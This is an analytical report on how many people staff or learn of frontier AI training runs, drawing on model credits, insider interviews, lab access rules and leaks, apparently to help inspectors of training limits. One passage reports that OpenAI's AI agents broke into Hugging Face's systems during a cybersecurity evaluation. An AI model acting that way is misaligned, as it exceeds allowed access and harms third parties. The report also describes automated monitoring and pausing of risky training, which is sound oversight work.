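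People on a sensitive project could make themselves even harder to find by listing a generic title without the project, omitting their employer or deleting their profile. Some workers may hide their employers. Privado has about 60 employees, but 230 LinkedIn users listed it as their employer, many of them in Spanish-speaking countries. "Privado" is Spanish for "private", and People Data Labs thinks it plausible that these users were trying to conceal where they worked.

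Weighting can't correct for a team whose members all lack profiles. If one engineer in ten has no profile, Revelio counts the nine visible engineers as ten. This corrects the total, but it assumes the missing engineer is like the other nine, which is wrong if the missing people all work on the same secret project. Their absence wouldn't be noticeable in the total either. If a hypothetical training-run team of 150 were missing from Revelio's count of Anthropic, the estimate would fall by about 3%, which is less than its existing error.

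Career profiles would be more useful to inspectors for finding individuals. They list past jobs with dates, so inspectors could look for people who left a company during or soon after a suspected run.

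## The run team as credited in technical reports

When a company releases a model, it sometimes publishes a technical report that ends with a list of the people who worked on the model. Such a list avoids the main weakness of career profiles because the company itself identifies the people. But it covers all the work on the model, from early experiments to the launch, not just pretraining, so it gives only a rough upper limit on the size of the run team.

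Baker and colleagues counted the names in three reports: OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and Google's *Gemini* (2023).

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors | Core as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85 | 287 | 30% |
| Llama 3 | 222 | 529 | 42% |
| Gemini | 712 | 1,254 | 57% |

Meta, Google and OpenAI define "core contributor" and "contributor" differently. At Meta, a core contributor worked on Llama 3 for at least two-thirds of the project, and a contributor for at least a fifth. At Google, a core contributor had "significant impact throughout the project", and a contributor was partially involved. OpenAI gives each core contributor a role, usually a lead role such as "Uptime and stability lead". A core contributor to GPT-4 is therefore closer to one of the team leads that Google names separately, which probably explains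 part of the difference in the last column.

Baker and colleagues also warn that the lists probably leave out data-centre construction and maintenance workers, suppliers' staff and some of the developers' own staff, such as product teams. For GPT-4, OpenAI does credit some of these in-house staff, including three product managers and people in legal, finance and communications roles. It names nobody from Microsoft, but thanks Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, for designing and managing infrastructure for the training.

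The counts may be off by a few because OpenAI spells several people's names more than one way and Meta lists two contributors twice.

Meta's definitions allow a rough estimate of how many people were on the project at once. The average team size is the sum of everyone's share of the project's duration. The 222 core contributors were there for between two-thirds and all of it, and the other 307 for between a fifth and two-thirds:

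lowest average = 222 × 2/3 + 307 × 1/5 ≈ 209

highest average = 222 × 1 + 307 × 2/3 ≈ 427

So the 529 names represent between 210 and 430 people at a typical moment, if Meta applied its definitions strictly. Some of them may also have had other duties. Meta thanks well over a hundred other people for smaller contributions, which would raise the average a little. All these people worked on a family of models of several sizes and on experiments with images, video and speech, so even the lower figure is too high for one training run.

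### GPT-4's credits, team by team

OpenAI's list is more useful than the other two because it sorts nearly all the names by the kind of work they did. The table gives the number of different names in each section. Many people appear in more than one section, so the columns add up to more than 85 and 287.

| Section of the credits | Core contributors | All names |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 18 | 68 |
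| Long context (handling longer texts) | 4 | 8 |
| Vision (handling images) | 14 | 38 |
| Reinforcement learning and alignment | 23 | 71 |
| Evaluation and analysis | 14 | about 130 |
| Deployment | 19 | 68 |

In the GPT-4 contributor list, about 137 people appear in at least one of the first four sections, which cover the training itself. The rest, roughly half, are credited only for testing GPT-4, launching it or supporting the company during that work. A company that trained a model in secret and never released it would need few of these people.

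The pretraining section comes closer than any other part of the three lists to describing a single training run. Besides the 18 core contributors, it has six subteams.

| Pretraining subteam | Names | Likely work |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cluster scaling | 10 | Making a very large cluster usable |
| Data | 36 | Finding, clearing and processing the training text |
| Distributed training infrastructure | 14 | Splitting the calculation across many chips |
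| Hardware correctness | 8 | Finding chips that fail or give wrong results |
| Optimization and architecture | 15 | Choosing the model's design and how it learns |
| "Training run babysitting" | 24 | Watching the run and dealing with problems |

OpenAI doesn't describe the subteams' work, so the last column is an interpretation of their names.

At OpenAI around 2022, mostly the same people built the training system and watched it run. All but one of the 24 babysitters are also listed elsewhere under pretraining, and 15 are core contributors, including Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Amin Tootoonchian, the system architect who later discussed GPT-4.5. The three core contributors missing from the babysitting list are the supercomputing lead and the managers of the dataset and optimization teams.

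In later stages, nine people watched the vision training, and 12 appear under "Flagship training runs" in the reinforcement learning section. The three lists overlap, so only 38 different people are credited with operating the main training of what was then OpenAI's most capable model. One engineer, Kyle Kosic, is on all three lists.

These credits suggest that the run team, T, is a few dozen people. The 68 names are a reasonable upper limit for OpenAI's own staff, because they include everyone who contributed to pretraining at any time, however briefly. The number of babysitters, 24, is a plausible size for the team while the model was training, but it isn't a strict lower limit, since some may have taken only an occasional shift and worked mostly on something else.

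Data work accounts for much of the difference. Of the 68 people, 26 appear under pretraining only for data, including two whom OpenAI also lists under legal work, and excluding all 26 leaves 42. A company that already had a suitable dataset could start another run without repeating most of that work, and the people who prepared the dataset might not work on the new run.

Baker and colleagues observe that large AI projects typically involve hundreds of people. All three lists support this for the full course of a model's development, from first experiments to public release. The number who prepare and operate one pretraining run can be several times smaller, which leaves whistleblower programmes with correspondingly fewer people to draw on.

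### Credited names as a share of OpenAI's staff

GPT-4 is also the only one of the three models whose credited team can sensibly be compared with a company-wide headcount from about the same time. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, according to press reports, and published the GPT-4 report in March.

| Group in the GPT-4 credits | People | Share of 375 employees |
|---|---|---|
| All contributors | 287 | 77% |
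| Core contributors | 85 | 23% |
| Everyone under pretraining | 68 | 18% |
| Pretraining babysitters | 24 | 6% |

With a run team of 68, at most 82% of employees could have been unaware of the run, and with a team of 24, at most 94%.

The percentages are only rough because the headcount is for one month, while the credits cover years of work. Most of GPT-4's pretraining data ends in September 2021, 17 months before the headcount, so some of the data work may be at least that old. The company was probably smaller during pretraining, so the run team's share of it was probably higher than the table shows.

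Some contributors had probably left by February 2023, so they count among the 287 but not the 375. The names Jack Rae and Pranav Shyam appear both in OpenAI's credits and among Gemini's core contributors. If these are the same two people, each worked for both companies within a fairly short period. Removing former employees would lower the percentages, but the credits don't give dates of employment.

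A small contribution also counts as one name in the credits, the same as a year of full-time work. About 60 people are listed as internal adversarial testers, who tried to make GPT-4 misbehave, and some may have spent only a few days on it. OpenAI also writes in its acknowledgements that "everyone at OpenAI has contributed to GPT-4", including the recruiters and executive assistants, which would make the share 100%.

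The 77% is therefore poor evidence about the run team but better evidence about how many employees knew of GPT-4 near its launch. By March 2023, most of OpenAI's employees had contributed to GPT-4 and must have known it existed. They didn't necessarily know about the pretraining run while it was under way, since many of the evaluation and deployment staff could have joined the project, or the company, after the run finished.

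### Why the Google and Meta lists say less about a run

The corresponding percentage for Google DeepMind would be misleading even with an accurate headcount. Google describes Gemini as a "cross-Google effort" with members from Google DeepMind, Google Research, Cloud and several other divisions. The 1,254 names include people from outside the lab, so dividing them by its headcount could give a result above 100%.

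Google's list is also broad, covering a family of models and the Gemini app, with separate leads for the app's factuality, multilingual abilities and serving (running the finished model for users). Google co-founder Sergey Brin is among the core contributors. Google names leads for text, data and other areas, including four for infrastructure and another four for the codebase and for splitting the training across chips. But it doesn't assign the hundreds of other contributors to those areas, so, unlike the GPT-4 list, Google's can't be used to count the pretraining staff.

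Even a list this long can be much shorter than a list of everyone who knows about the model. Tens of thousands of Google employees tried Gemini Advanced, a version of the chatbot, in the first 14 hours of internal product testing, which took place long after pretraining had begun.

Meta's list has no division by task either, but its report describes two barriers within the project. A separate team obtained and processed the pretraining data, and had strong incentives to keep out material from public benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Only a small group of researchers who did not help develop the model could carry out and see the human evaluations. Meta set up these barriers to keep its test results reliable, and everyone on both sides presumably knew about Llama 3. Still, the barriers show that a large project can work normally when some members cannot see what others are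 doing. Meta calls such arrangements pivotal to the project's success.

### Lists since 2024

The three counted lists date from 2023 and 2024, and none comes from Anthropic or xAI. Since then, pretraining teams may have grown with the clusters, or stayed small because better software automates more of the work, so applying the range of 24 to 68 to a 2026 model would require other evidence.

Google was still naming individual contributors in July 2025, in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), but this doesn't establish what OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI did in 2025 and 2026. A long list of names is also of limited use without a breakdown like the one OpenAI gave for GPT-4, because a higher total could reflect a larger training team, a more generous policy on credit, or a product with more features.

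When a company credits only itself, outsiders lose the total, the breakdown, and a way to check the company's answers. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could identify the relevant employees from publication records and social media, and could check whether a company puts forward about the normal number of people for a role. Credits like GPT-4's would help with both. If a company sent eight people to be interviewed as its whole pretraining staff, an inspector could point to the 68 names credited in 2023 and ask who had taken over the rest of the work. No company would publish credits for a secret run, but the credits for its public models would still identify many of the people with the skills to carry one out.

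## The run team as described by insiders and small developers

GPT-4's credits suggest a run team of 24 to 68 people, but they describe work OpenAI did around 2022. For newer models, the best evidence is what people at the labs have said in interviews and to investors. Their numbers range from about five people to about 500, mostly because some speakers were counting the staff on one training run, while others were counting a permanent pretraining team that works on many runs and experiments, or a whole research organisation.

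| Company | Date | Number of people | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | over 40 | Permanent team that trains its language models |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | "hundreds" | Everyone who worked on GPT-4.5 (or possibly GPT-4) |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 5 to 10 | Imagined team that retrains GPT-4 with current tools |
| Meta | September 2025 | "a few dozen" | TBD Lab, the unit that builds its next models |
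| OpenAI | December 2025 | about 500 | Core research organisation |
| Google DeepMind | After Gemini 3's release in November 2025 | 150 to 200 | Permanent pretraining team |
| Meta | 2026 | about 100 | TBD Lab |

None of these figures is for xAI, so the range for T at the end of this section rests on the other four companies.

### Permanent teams and research organisations

The most useful recent figure comes from Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads pretraining for Google DeepMind's Gemini models. TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3*, a summary of an interview with him, quotes him as saying that maybe 150 to 200 people work on pretraining day to day, across data, model design, infrastructure and evaluation. The summary misspells his name, which casts some doubt on its accuracy, but the number is in a direct quotation.

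Borgeaud was describing a permanent team. He said much of its daily work is running and monitoring experiments, analysing data and collecting results, which he expects AI agents to speed up. Some of those experiments prepare the next large run, but others may lead nowhere or serve a later model, so 150 to 200 is better read as an upper limit on T for the lab's own staff. That is still far below the 1,254 names on Google's much broader list for the first Gemini.

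Anthropic's comparable figure dates from May 2024, when Rob Wiblin interviewed Nick Joseph on a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Wiblin introduced Joseph as Anthropic's head of training and the manager of over 40 people focused on training its large language models. Anthropic probably had between 480 and 570 employees at the time, judging by its headcounts at the end of 2023 and 2024, so the team was about 7–8% of the company. The same share of 5,300 employees would be roughly 370 to 440 people. That is probably too many, since Anthropic has hired heavily in sales, but the team has very likely grown since 2024.

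*Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws* (bigdegenenergy, 2025), a summary of a later interview with Joseph, reports that as a team grows, specialists get more out of each part of the training, but the team may lose some of its understanding of the whole. Compared with a team of 40, a team of 200 therefore doesn't necessarily give inspectors five times as many people who could describe the run, since a specialist in data filtering may know little about the cluster.

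Meta has described a smaller group, TBD Lab, which was developing its next generation of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which a company builds its products. In September 2025 Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that the lab had "a few dozen" researchers and engineers, according to Reuters' *Meta's TBD Lab research unit has 'a few dozen' researchers and engineers* (2025). *Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI*, a press report that cites people familiar with the unit, says that by 2026 it had about 100 handpicked researchers, who worked in a restricted part of Meta's headquarters.

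Even 100 people is less than half the number of core contributors to Llama 3, but the comparison may understate how many people TBD Lab relies on, because Meta has infrastructure staff in other parts of the company who may keep the lab's chips running. Li also had a reason to stress how small the unit was, because she was presenting it to investors as having an unusual concentration of talent. On the other hand, a unit that builds complete models presumably does post-training too, so some of its staff would not belong to the pretraining run team.

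In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, referred to "a company of 500 people". OpenAI had thousands of employees by then, and Chen agreed when the interviewer suggested that he meant the core of the research team. Those 500 people work on much more than pretraining. Every month or two, Chen and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank about 300 projects, partly to decide which ones get computing power.

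If everybody worked on only one project, the average project would have fewer than two people. Training a frontier model takes more than that, so many of the other projects must be tiny or share their staff. Chen also said that more computing power goes into exploratory research than into training the final model. If OpenAI divides its researchers in roughly the same way, fewer than 250 of the 500 work on the final model at any one time, including those who do post-training. The company may divide its people differently from its chips.

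R, the research and engineering staff, also includes engineers who build products, so 500 is not a count of R either. But the 500 probably include some of the engineers who matter most to a large run. Chen said that OpenAI does not rank researchers above engineers, since building a big model depends so much on making the code on each chip faster and getting the numerical details right. He added that OpenAI had spent the previous six months strengthening pretraining and building a team around it, but he did not say how large that team was.

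### GPT-4.5 and the team that could retrain GPT-4

The only public statements about the staff needed for particular runs at a frontier lab come from a conversation OpenAI released in April 2025 between Sam Altman and three of the people who had trained GPT-4.5: Alex Paino, Amin Tootoonchian and Daniel Selsam. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of automated notes on the conversation, making GPT-4.5 took "hundreds of people" and almost all of OpenAI's effort. Business Insider reported the remark as being about GPT-4.

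The remark would be nearly literal for GPT-4, since OpenAI credited 287 people and had 375 employees just before the release. It fits GPT-4.5 less well because OpenAI had already grown to 770 employees by late 2023. In that case, "almost all of OpenAI's effort" might refer to its researchers or its chips. For both models, the hundreds of people include everyone who contributed to a long project.

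OpenAI staff said they began work on GPT-4.5 about two years before the conversation and about a year before training started. The gap between planning and training was therefore closer to one year than to the two years given in ZenML's summary. Machine-learning and systems staff worked closely together for the six to nine months before training, and OpenAI did several very large test runs to find problems early. Hundreds of people can work on a project this long without hundreds working on it in any given month.

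Altman then asked how many people it would take to retrain GPT-4 from scratch with everything OpenAI now had. Paino thought maybe five to ten. OpenAI had already used methods from the GPT-4.5 project to train GPT-4o, a model of about GPT-4's ability, and he said that run had taken far fewer people.

Paino's five to ten people would be about 7% to 15% of the 68 whom OpenAI credited for pretraining GPT-4. The comparison is not quite fair, because he was answering a hypothetical question off the cuff and his small team would inherit a working cluster, tested software, a prepared dataset and the results of years of experiments. It would also still need technicians to replace broken machines. His answer is a good guide to how few people inside OpenAI would have to work on the run itself, but it does not mean that ten people could build GPT-4 outside the company.

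An agreement that limits the size of training runs might well set the limit at or below a scale that the labs have already reached. A company could then break the rule by secretly repeating a run it had done before, using people and software it already had, and would not need anything like the GPT-4.5 effort. It would need more people if it secretly tried to go well beyond its largest previous run.

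### Why the first run at a new scale takes more people

Much of the difference comes from hardware failures. Large training runs are usually synchronous, which means that the chips must exchange results at every step, so one broken chip can stop all of them. If each of n chips causes an average of λ interruptions a day, then

expected interruptions per day = n × λ

and ten times as many chips bring ten times as many interruptions.

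Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips and reported 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of the run, or nearly eight a day. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop about once every half hour. No team could restart a run by hand that often for months. In Meta's run, software handled nearly all the interruptions, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. Skilled people had to write and test that software, but once it works, a later run of the same size needs far fewer of them.

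New hardware also fails more often at first. The GPT-4.5 staff said that failure rates were high early in the run, when nobody yet understood all the faults of the new generation of chips, and fell significantly later. Engineers who plan for the later failure rate will therefore have too few working machines and too much repair work in the first weeks. When they start a second run on the same cluster, they have already found most of those faults.

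Networking was another problem for GPT-4.5. No single cluster had enough chips, so OpenAI had to train the model across several. It also had to change how the software managed the state of the run, which includes the model's current parameters and everything else needed to resume after a stop. Tootoonchian said several strands of work had to come together in a short time to make this possible. *GPT 4.5* quotes him as saying the run was at the limit of what OpenAI could handle with its earlier software. For the next tenfold increase, he most wanted better fault tolerance, so that a massive run would be easier to operate.

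Numerical errors can be harder to find than broken machines because the run may continue despite them. During GPT-4.5's training, a crash occurred only once every hundred or thousand steps, which would have been easy to dismiss, and the run showed several other symptoms that seemed unrelated. The engineers voted on the most likely cause, and the fewest votes went to the correct one, a bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. OpenAI mostly ran its own code on the chips and used PyTorch's versions only for uncommon operations, which may be why the run reached code that few other users had run. One engineer fixed the bug, and all the symptoms disappeared.

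A bug like this may take a team weeks to find, but later teams don't have to look for it because the fix is already in the software. Later teams also have an easier time judging whether a run is going wrong. The GPT-4.5 staff said that the measurements often looked bad and that about half of these alarms came to nothing. Someone repeating a run can compare each worrying curve with the one from last time, while the first team has to work out what it means, which may take several specialists.

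OpenAI staff also said that they almost always launch a run with known issues unresolved and work on them as it proceeds. Early in GPT-4.5's training, their status tracker showed a completion time of about two years, which came down as they made the system faster. On a first attempt, then, many of the engineers who prepare a run are still working on it after the launch.

Selsam also gave the simpler reason that something is much easier to do once you know somebody has done it. A team that repeats a recipe can skip the experiments that failed and doesn't have to wonder whether a bad result means a bug or a dead end.

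### Small developers

Small developers show what pretraining requires without most of a larger company's other work. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 384 high-end chips for nearly a month. Hugging Face's playbook for training models suggests that two or three people with enough chips could now pretrain something like Llama 3, and that a team needs more people mainly when it adds abilities such as handling images or more languages.

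That is even lower than Paino's estimate, and the SmolLM3 run gives some reason to doubt it. The team had trained on about a trillion tokens, a tenth of the total, when it found an error in how the software set up the parameters on different chips and had to start again. Losing that much work would be far more expensive on 100,000 chips than on the 384 used for SmolLM3, and a frontier lab would gladly pay a few more engineers to prevent it.

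An older record from Meta shows how few people can operate a run. In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, together with the logbook of the researchers who took turns being on call. The paper on the model, *OPT* by Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), has 19 authors, some of whom worked on smaller models or on testing. Training took about two months on 992 chips. The researchers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times and replaced over 100 machines, each holding several chips.

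The work seems to have changed less than the scale. Altman's colleagues said they watched loss curves a lot during GPT-4.5's training, and the web note *GPT 4.5* likens this to the OPT-175B logs. The big difference is that people have to step in less often when something breaks. Meta's researchers restarted OPT-175B by hand about as many times in five days as Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly in 54 days of training Llama 3, which used about 16 times as many chips.

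Both small projects were a long way from the frontier, judging by parameters multiplied by tokens:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Computation relative to OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (2022) | 175 billion | 180 billion | 1 |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | 3 billion | 11 trillion | about 1 |
| Largest Llama 3 model (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | about 200 |

The largest Llama 3 model therefore needed around 200 times as much computation as either of the others, and labs have trained larger models since.

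The small teams also relied on other people's work. Meta modelled OPT-175B on GPT-3, whose design OpenAI had already published, and rented the chips from a cloud provider. Hugging Face started from a design close to Llama's and trained SmolLM3 largely on public datasets. Neither team had to invent a new kind of model or build a data centre. An existing frontier lab attempting an undeclared run would have the same advantages from its own designs, data and clusters, so these cases still have some value as a lower bound.

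### A range for the run team

A frontier lab probably has between about 10 and 200 people working on a single training run. The low end applies to a run that repeats a known recipe on a cluster the lab has already used, and the high end applies to a first attempt at a new scale.

| Kind of run | Likely T | Evidence for the lower figure | Evidence for the higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of a known recipe | 10 to 40 | Paino's estimate of 5 to 10 for GPT-4 | 24 people who watched GPT-4's pretraining; over 40 on Anthropic's training team in 2024 |
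| First run at a new scale | 50 to 200 | 68 people credited with GPT-4's pretraining; about 100 at TBD Lab | 150 to 200 on Gemini's pretraining team |

The lower limit is 10 rather than five because a long run needs attention at night and at weekends. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty throughout takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. A run needs expertise in at least the cluster and the model, which doubles that to 8.4 people before allowing for holidays and illness. A lab with good automation could manage with fewer, because engineers could sleep through most nights and respond only to alarms, but it would then depend on a handful of people not resigning, falling ill or making the same mistake.

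The upper limit is less certain. Borgeaud's 150 to 200 people include some who were working on later models, so the figure is too high for one run, but it may not include the engineers elsewhere in Google who operate its data centres. The "hundreds" who worked on GPT-4.5 would raise the limit only if most of them worked at the same time and mainly on pretraining, and nothing in Altman's conversation suggests they did. For a single run at a new scale, about 100 people seems more likely than 200.

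The lower part of the range deserves more weight for secret runs. A lab would have good reason to use a method it had already tested and to involve as few people as possible, and the GPT-4 estimate suggests that it could leave out most of its pretraining staff.

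## Who is told about a run: access rules, staff announcements and leaks

Even if only 10 to 200 people work on a run, thousands of their colleagues may know about it. Evidence about the size of this informed group, K, comes from the labs' access rules, executives' announcements to staff, and leaks. The access rules that have become public mostly protect training methods and finished models. They don't seem to stop employees from knowing that their company is training a large model.

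Compartmentation means restricting information about a project to named people who need it for their work. A company can apply it to its training methods, the model's weights (the parameters that training produces), or the project's existence. Someone can know that a run is under way without seeing its code or weights, so compartmentation reduces K only if the company hides the project's existence.

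### Access rules at OpenAI

In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing several unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had tightened its internal security. The many outlets that summarised the article all rely on those same people. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024 and sped up after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025.

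OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Limits on what employees can see would do little against distillation, which needs only the answers customers receive. Such limits make more sense against spies and leakers. US authorities had warned technology start-ups in 2024 that foreign adversaries were trying harder to get their data. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Financial Times that the company was investing heavily in security, and OpenAI denied that it was reacting to a particular breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

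OpenAI calls its access system "information tenting". Employees can work on a sensitive project only after the company has "read them in", or cleared them for it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that the barriers between teams covered code, data and conversations. Futurism reports that OpenAI restricted access to information such as algorithms and new product developments, and limited where staff could discuss it.

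The best-known case is o1, a model codenamed Strawberry that OpenAI developed in 2024. Reports differ slightly on who could discuss it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, people working on o1 could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that only cleared employees could talk about o1 in communal office spaces, and that everyone else had to keep quiet or go elsewhere. If Maginative is right, some people without clearance knew enough about o1 to want to talk about it. Either rule would limit what others could learn from the o1 team, but the rest of the company could still have heard of the project.

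One person told the Financial Times that at OpenAI, "you either had everything or nothing" at first. OpenAI later began telling more people about only the parts of a project they needed. This may have increased the number of people who knew a project existed while reducing what each of them knew. K can therefore grow while a company's access rules become more precise.

OpenAI protects its model weights separately from information about its training runs. It keeps internal systems offline unless someone approves a connection, and it uses fingerprint scans to control entry to sensitive areas. An engineer could know the hour a run finished without being able to copy the model.

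OpenAI also grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people in just over a year, according to former employee Calvin French-Owen, whose account Willison (2025) summarises. When he left, he was already in the top 30% by length of service. New employees have had less time to make friends on other teams and hear about their work, so this growth probably reduced informal knowledge of projects even where OpenAI had no rule against sharing it.

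### Anthropic, Meta and the other labs

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a similar policy on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. In the previous few months, Anthropic had begun telling people about each of its "compute multipliers" only if they needed to know. These multipliers are architectural improvements that make training more efficient, which has the same effect as adding computing power. Very few people could therefore leak all the multipliers, although more could leak one. Amodei compared the approach to that of intelligence agencies and resistance cells.

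The secret here is the method, so a researcher might know a run's schedule, its cluster and the model's purpose while understanding only one of the multipliers that went into it. Amodei also mentioned a "two key system" for the weights, which presumably requires two people to approve access. Neither measure would keep colleagues from knowing that Anthropic was training a new model, which would have been difficult to hide anyway in a company of around 150 employees at the time.

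Amodei argued that if everyone in a company of 1,000 people knows every secret, the company is guaranteed to have a leaker and a spy. He was speaking figuratively, but Anthropic now has more than five times that many employees, so its rules may well be stricter than they were in 2023. He also said that Anthropic had taken other security measures that it kept unannounced to hide them from adversaries. If other labs think the same way, their published rules are deliberately incomplete too.

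He acknowledged that these measures would not have stopped a state that had made stealing Anthropic's weights its top priority. Such a state could probably also have found out what Anthropic was training, which is encouraging for governments that would rely on their intelligence services to check an agreement. Anthropic has had three years to improve its defences since then.

Meta separates some staff by task, through barriers around Llama 3's training data, and some physically, through barriers around TBD Lab's offices. But people who can't enter an office may still know what happens there, and Meta has told investors about the lab.

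Google DeepMind and xAI are missing from this comparison, but they may have such rules too. Google's mass internal testing of Gemini Advanced is evidence only of wide access late in a project.

### What executives told staff, and what reached the press

Several models became public knowledge before their planned release in 2026. Some of the information leaked, and some came from the companies themselves.

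| Model | Date | What the public learned | Route | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avocado (Meta) | By 21 January 2026 | Its codename, and that Meta had completed its first new models internally | Press reports and Meta's chief technology officer | 11 weeks |
| Avocado (Meta) | 4 February 2026 | It had finished pretraining and done well in tests | Leaked memo | 9 weeks |
| Spud (OpenAI) | First half of 2026 | It had finished pretraining | Leaked memo | A few weeks, by OpenAI's estimate |
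| Astra (OpenAI) | 7 August 2026 | It might have dangerous hacking abilities | Statement by OpenAI | About 4 weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | 28 September 2026 | OpenAI had cancelled its October release | Press report with comments from an executive | No release |

The clearest example of an announcement to staff comes from OpenAI. The Information reports that Sam Altman told employees the company had completed the initial development of its next major model, codenamed Spud. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*, he told them in a memo, and the completed stage was pretraining.

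At the same time, Altman told staff that he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams and that OpenAI would shut down its Sora video app. Such news concerns a whole company, so he was probably writing to all or nearly all employees. If so, K for Spud was close to OpenAI's entire headcount some weeks before the release.

However, Altman sent the memo after pretraining had ended. An employee who first heard about Spud from the memo could not have told anyone about pretraining while it was under way, which is when inspectors would most want to know. Some employees would have noticed the competition for chips earlier. Staff had complained that Sora was a drag on OpenAI's computing resources, and OpenAI closed it partly to free up computing power for Spud. Large projects take chips from other teams, and at least the managers of those teams are likely to find out why.

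A second OpenAI memo leaked before Spud's release. The Decoder reported that it dealt with commercial matters, including how Anthropic reports its revenue, and promised that Spud would make all of OpenAI's products significantly better. Knowledge of the model had therefore spread beyond the researchers, but outsiders still had to guess which product it would become. gentic.news' *OpenAI Completes GPT-5.5 'Spud' Pretraining, Reportedly Halts Sora for Compute*, which relies on a commentator's post, reported a widespread belief that Spud was GPT-5.5.

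At Meta, the known announcement went to a narrower group. Megan Fu, a product manager at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote in a memo that Avocado had finished pretraining and was the company's most capable base model, meaning one that has not yet gone through post-training. She added that it outperformed the best freely available base models, according to The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year*. Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site, describes the recipients only as "some employees". Times of AI dates the memo to 20 January. The Information reported it on 4 February, so the contents stayed out of the press for about two weeks.

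By then, Avocado was already known outside Meta. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told Reuters that the new lab had completed its first models internally and still had a lot of post-training to do, as The Decoder's *Meta's AI lab ships first models internally after six months* reports. eWEEK's *Meta’s Superintelligence Labs Hits First Breakthrough AI Models* (2026) used the codename on 21 January. The leaked memo mainly added test results and a clear statement that pretraining was over.

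On 8 April Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Fortune (2026). Muse Spark is very probably the finished version of Avocado, and the times in the table are based on that assumption. If so, Meta's employees and the public had at least 11 weeks to learn about the model before anyone outside the company could use it.

These leaks are weak evidence that employees would report a violation. A person who gives a reporter a codename reveals a product that the company will soon advertise anyway, and the company may not look very hard for the source. Reporting a forbidden run to inspectors could end the project and the employee's career. But a whistleblower may also have moral reasons to speak that someone leaking product news lacks, so the rate of leaks could overstate or understate how often employees would report violations.

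### OpenAI in August and September 2026

OpenAI disclosed much more about its unreleased models in these two months, largely because it had security problems to explain. In July its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an upcoming model called Astra. "Critical" is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

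Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and had told the White House it planned to delay the model's release. Earlier the same week, members of its technical staff had said at Black Hat, a security conference, that the company was slowing down research to improve security. So some fairly ordinary employees knew about the slowdown and had permission to discuss it in public.

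On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained the restrictions. Work with Astra now had to run in strictly isolated environments, and a significant number of Astra workloads remained on hold until engineers had moved them there. These rules limited what the model could reach. They were not designed to limit which employees knew about it, and they probably led more of them to find out. Staff had already had to review OpenAI's research workloads one by one after the Hugging Face incident, and researchers waiting for their experiments to resume presumably wanted to know the reason for the delay.

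The new monitoring could also involve people who would otherwise have had little to do with a run. OpenAI requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning that involves tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. When the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity.

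OpenAI also protected the weights more tightly. Its system card for Astra mentions encrypted checkpoints, so access to the storage would not by itself let someone use a saved copy of the model.

In the post of 18 August, OpenAI also wrote that its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), so any employee who followed the news could have known about it ten days earlier. The first post called the run "planned" and the second called it "restarted", so it is unclear whether any training happened before the hold.

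For that run, K may have been close to N. But the post of 18 August did not give the number of chips, the length of the run or the model it was for. An employee who knew only what the post said could have told inspectors that OpenAI was planning a very large run, but not whether it would exceed a limit on computing power.

On 3 September, the day OpenAI began to release Astra, it said that it had built the model on its largest-ever training run, with more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). By that day the press was also reporting on an unusual feature of Astra's architecture, known as recurrent depth or looped transformers. Kahn (2026) explains in Fortune that this feature can make a model considerably more efficient. Amodei would call such an improvement a compute multiplier, the sort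 of secret that compartmentation is meant to protect.

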